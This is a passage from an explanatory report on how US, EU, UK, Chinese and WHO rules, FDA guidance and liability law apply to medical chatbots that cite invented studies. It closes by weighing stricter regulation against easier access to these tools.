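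The fourth condition would catch some invented evidence, but only in tools for professionals. The FDA gives the example of a program that ranks depression treatments for doctors. It remains a device partly because the doctor can't see the full reports of the studies behind the ranking. A program that cited a nonexistent trial would presumably fail for the same reason, since the doctor would have nothing to review. Failing doesn't make a product illegal, but it does subject it to device rules. The exemption doesn't cover tools for patients, who are less able to judge a study, however good the sources are.

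Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle can also escape regulation. A sleep tracker marketed without mention of disease is not a medical device. An app that teaches relaxation to help people live with migraine may be one, but the FDA chooses not to enforce its device rules against such products if they are low-risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*.

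FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) does not cover a product that offers guidance on treatment or refers to diagnostic thresholds. A chatbot could therefore fall inside and outside the policy within one conversation, for example by advising a user to go to bed earlier, which is covered, and then interpreting a liver test, which is not. The FDA also states that coverage is not evidence that a product is safe or effective.

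In practice, the FDA has left general chatbots alone. When it announced new guidance in January 2026, then-commissioner Marty Makary said of tools that simply provide information, "we're not going to outrun that lion" (Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*). He added that the agency would not shut down a tool over one inaccurate result.

Patients can do little to make the FDA act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about the FDA, the US Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce its rules. Martin and Peile want the FDA to be required to act, but that would probably take a new law.

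If the FDA treated a consumer chatbot as a device, an invented study could become a safety problem the company had to address. The company's reports of serious harm would also have to go into the FDA's MAUDE database.

### The FDA's plans for generative AI

In November 2024, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed devices that use generative AI, and a year later it discussed digital mental health devices, according to MedTech Dive. In a summary on generative AI devices, FDA staff noted that such a device may use models that are not themselves medical devices. A regulated symptom checker could therefore get its answers from an unregulated general model.

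On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for public comments on its discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper proposes assessing risk by how far the software goes beyond informing people to directing them or acting on its own, and by how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be.

An answer that cites an invented trial of ginger tea for nausea would rank low on both measures. An answer that approves taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once would rank higher, because it tells someone what to do and could injure them. The importance of invented evidence would therefore depend mainly on the action it supports. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it could leave a common fault unregulated if each instance seems minor.

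The range of possible questions and answers may be too large for traditional testing of generative AI devices, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, a report from a society of regulatory specialists. The FDA is considering an approach, inspired by how clinicians qualify, that would require a product to demonstrate its competence. But models make up journal articles, which doctors who know a subject rarely do. Exams written for doctors would therefore need extra questions that are likely to make a model invent sources, and graders who look those sources up.

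Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, picks out two other proposals that bear on invented evidence:

- The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. Fabricated references would suit such monitoring, because a program can look up each one.
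- The maker of the finished device would have to evaluate it, even if another company supplies the underlying model. The FDA asks how makers could detect and respond to that company's updates, any of which might change the fabrication rate.

The paper suggests that patient-facing products may need stronger controls because lay users are less able to spot errors (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

None of this is binding. The FDA says the paper isn't draft guidance and doesn't address whether the agency has legal authority for these approaches. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the agency's authority over software that can perform a doctor's duties. Covington notes that the paper doesn't settle which software counts as a device, and that formal guidance could be months or years away. The FDA published its first discussion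 paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed several years later.

### False claims in advertising

Advertising law applies to chatbots whether or not they are medical devices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices in the United States, expects companies to have scientific evidence for their health claims. In 2015 it took action against the marketers of two phone apps, MelApp and Mole Detective, alleging that they lacked adequate evidence for their claims that the apps could assess the risk of melanoma from a photograph. In 2024 it brought a similar case outside medicine against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer.

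A Texas case came closer to dealing with invented medical evidence. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that such figures were probably inaccurate. In a 2024 settlement, the company denied wrongdoing and agreed to explain how it calculated any such rate it advertised.

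These laws mainly govern what a company says about its product. They would cover a false promise that a chatbot never invents studies, or an advertisement that cites a nonexistent trial. They are harder to apply when a chatbot invents a study in a private conversation with a patient, unless the company has misled people about how reliable its answers are.

### State laws on medical chatbots

State legislatures have written more specific rules. California's two best-known laws bind different groups, and Illinois and Nevada have concentrated on mental health.

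| Law | Who is bound | Requirement | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030, in force since January 2025 | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices | AI-written messages about a patient's health must carry a notice and explain how to reach a person | Licensing penalties for facilities; medical boards for doctors |
| California AB 489, in force since January 2026 | Companies that develop or deploy AI | No titles or phrases implying that the AI has a healthcare licence or that a licensed person is giving the advice | Professional licensing boards; each use is a separate violation |
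| Illinois therapy law, August 2025 | People and companies offering therapy | AI may not provide therapy in place of a licensed professional | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada AB 406, July 2025 | AI providers | They may not represent that their AI can provide mental healthcare | Up to $15,000 per violation |

AB 3030 does not apply to an ordinary conversation with ChatGPT, because OpenAI is not the patient's clinic. When a clinic uses a chatbot covered by the law, the chat window must display the AI notice throughout the conversation. The clinic needs no notice if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. That review might catch a wrong dose, but the law doesn't require anyone to check the references, so an invented study could reach the patient with or without a notice.

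AB 489 applies to chatbot developers, but it concerns impersonation, so a chatbot called "Health Helper" could cite a nonexistent trial without violating it. Calling the chatbot "Dr Ava, MD" could break the law even if its advice were perfect. Nevada's law also concerns how a company presents its product. Illinois could act against a chatbot that provides therapy without a licensed professional, whatever the quality of its sources.

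Martin and Peile count more than 200 AI statutes in 48 states and describe them as mostly narrow, covering transparency, consumer protection and child safety. Some of these laws may not last, because in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order authorising the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but companies may be slower to comply with rules that a court might strike down.

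### Europe, China and the World Health Organization

EU law also relies on intended purpose, but defines it by what the manufacturer states in the label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. This definition doesn't include what the company knows about how people actually use the product, so a consistent disclaimer probably protects a chatbot better in Europe than in the United States. Anil and colleagues conclude that a patient-facing model intended to inform diagnosis, prevention, monitoring or treatment is likely to count as medical device software. A model intended for general health information may not, though data protection and consumer law still apply.

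EU rules generally place software that counts as a medical device in class IIa or higher if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The exact class depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do. An independent body must assess the software before it is sold. These rules cover symptom checkers that suggest a diagnosis. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that software for detecting drug interactions and excessive doses can be a medical device even though it doesn't act on the body itself.

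A medical device maker has to control known risks, so an assessor could demand evidence that its software doesn't invent studies. Data protection law offers little help with a general chatbot, because it requires companies to keep personal data accurate, and an invented trial usually contains no data about the patient. The trial may contain false data about a real scientist, though, if the chatbot names one as the author.

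The EU's AI Act also classes medical software that needs an independent assessment as high-risk. Such software must meet requirements for accuracy, risk management and human oversight, though these had not begun to apply by early December 2026. Companies must make sure that people using other chatbots know they are dealing with AI. Developers of the most powerful general models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, including risks to public health. A persistent pattern of dangerous, fabricated medical information might count as such a risk, but a single fabricated reference would not.

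Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) takes a similar approach. It said in 2023 that a general language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but a model adapted for medical purposes probably is one. An older version of the British guidance *Medical device stand-alone software including apps* applies this reasoning to symptom checkers, which may be devices if they identify the conditions that match a person's symptoms or indicate how likely each match is. As in the EU, regulators could examine invented evidence in such an app but have little power over the same invention in a general chatbot.

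China more directly regulates what public chatbots produce. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to take effective measures to make their output more accurate and reliable. That wording could cover an invented study, but the rules set no acceptable fabrication rate. Separate 2022 rules on online medical care prohibit using AI to replace a doctor or to generate prescriptions automatically.

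The World Health Organization (WHO) cannot punish companies. Its guidance on large models recommends that governments assign an agency to assess and approve models intended for healthcare, and that they require independent audits after release when a model is widely used. These audits could count fabricated references. Anil and colleagues say it is unclear how to apply such international guidance when patients use a chatbot directly.

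### Suing over an invented study

An injured patient may sue even if no regulator acts. In a negligence claim, the patient has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury.

Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that a trial found it safe to stop her blood thinner. The trial doesn't exist, and she stops taking the drug and has a stroke. The fabricated reference would help her argue that the company was careless, because a database search could have exposed it. To show that the reference itself caused her stroke, she would have to prove that she relied on it. The invented trial did not cause the stroke if she would have stopped the drug without it, though the chatbot's bad advice still may have.

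An injured person may not have to prove carelessness under product liability law, since many claims require only that a defective product caused harm. But they would first have to overcome a long-standing distinction between products and information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A US appeals court rejected their claim against the publisher because product liability did not cover the ideas in a book.

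Chatbots don't fall clearly on either side of that line. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The woman's lawyers would therefore do better to challenge the lack of a reference checker than the words of the answer. A court could still treat the chatbot's answer like the book in the mushroom case.

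In 2021 the EU's highest court held that incorrect health advice in an Austrian newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. EU countries must apply a new product liability directive from 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and makes defects in complex technology easier to prove, but its preamble states that information is not a product. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's answer counts as software or as information.

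A claim of unlicensed practice, like those Scott Winters and David Rosenthal make against OpenAI, avoids this problem because it depends on whether the chatbot diagnosed or treated someone. It could succeed even if the chatbot cited nothing. But legislators wrote most licensing laws for people, and courts have not settled how far a company practises medicine through software.

Companies have several defences besides attacking the link between the answer and the injury:

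- **Warnings.** In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued because ChatGPT had invented a legal accusation against him. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because of the product's warnings about mistakes. That was a defamation case in which the journalist who received the answer did not believe it, so it may not help a company whose user believed a false dose.
- **The user's own choices.** A patient who ignored a doctor or hid symptoms may recover less, or nothing, depending on the state.
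- **Free speech.** Companies can argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers. Courts have not settled how far it does.
- **Section 230.** This US law shields online services from liability for information that somebody else provides. It fits a search result better than a study that the company's own model made up.

Anil and colleagues found that legal discussion in studies of patient-facing chatbots focuses on liability and consent. There is still a gap in the discussion of device classification and safety duties, which could prevent injuries rather than compensate people for them.

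### Stricter rules or easier access

Martin and Peile consider chatbots more dangerous than older health websites because their answers appear to apply medical knowledge to the reader's own case. They argue that people with little money have a strong incentive to accept a falsely reassuring answer, which can delay treatment and make it more expensive. They cite falsified studies and misleading advice among the harms. Their figure of nearly 50% misleading advice is similar to the result of the *BMJ Open* audit. That audit used leading questions, so its result is a poor guide to ordinary conversations.

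Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. The groups argue that the companies that make these tools are best equipped to evaluate them. Providers would benefit from shifting responsibility to developers, but they are right that a clinic can't inspect how a company trained its model. The argument is even stronger when patients use these tools at home.

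Opponents of stricter rules stress the benefits patients could lose. Makary argued that many AI tools improve over time and that the FDA's old model of approval doesn't suit them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that poorly designed rules could delay useful tools, discourage investment and hand leadership in medical AI to other countries. It says these tools could improve diagnosis and widen access to care in underserved communities. It also asks the FDA not to apply the word "device" to software outside the legal definition.

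The Chamber represents developers of AI models, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but it doesn't oppose all regulation. It supports the FDA's two-part approach to risk and warns that rules can be badly designed "in either direction". RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice on how to proceed.

Nobody has shown whether device regulation would prevent more injuries than it would cause by delaying useful answers, which is the most important question in the debate. The case for regulation is clearest for specific functions, such as recommending a dose or telling someone to stop a medicine, because a mistake can injure a person quickly and an official label often provides a standard to check the answer against.

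Invented references need a narrower remedy than full device approval. A legislature could require any chatbot that offers medical references to check that each publication exists and to label those it can't find. The check would not slow the release of new models much or stop chatbots from discussing symptoms. China's general duty of accuracy could perhaps support such a requirement, but none of the American, European or British rules described here imposes it on consumer chatbots.
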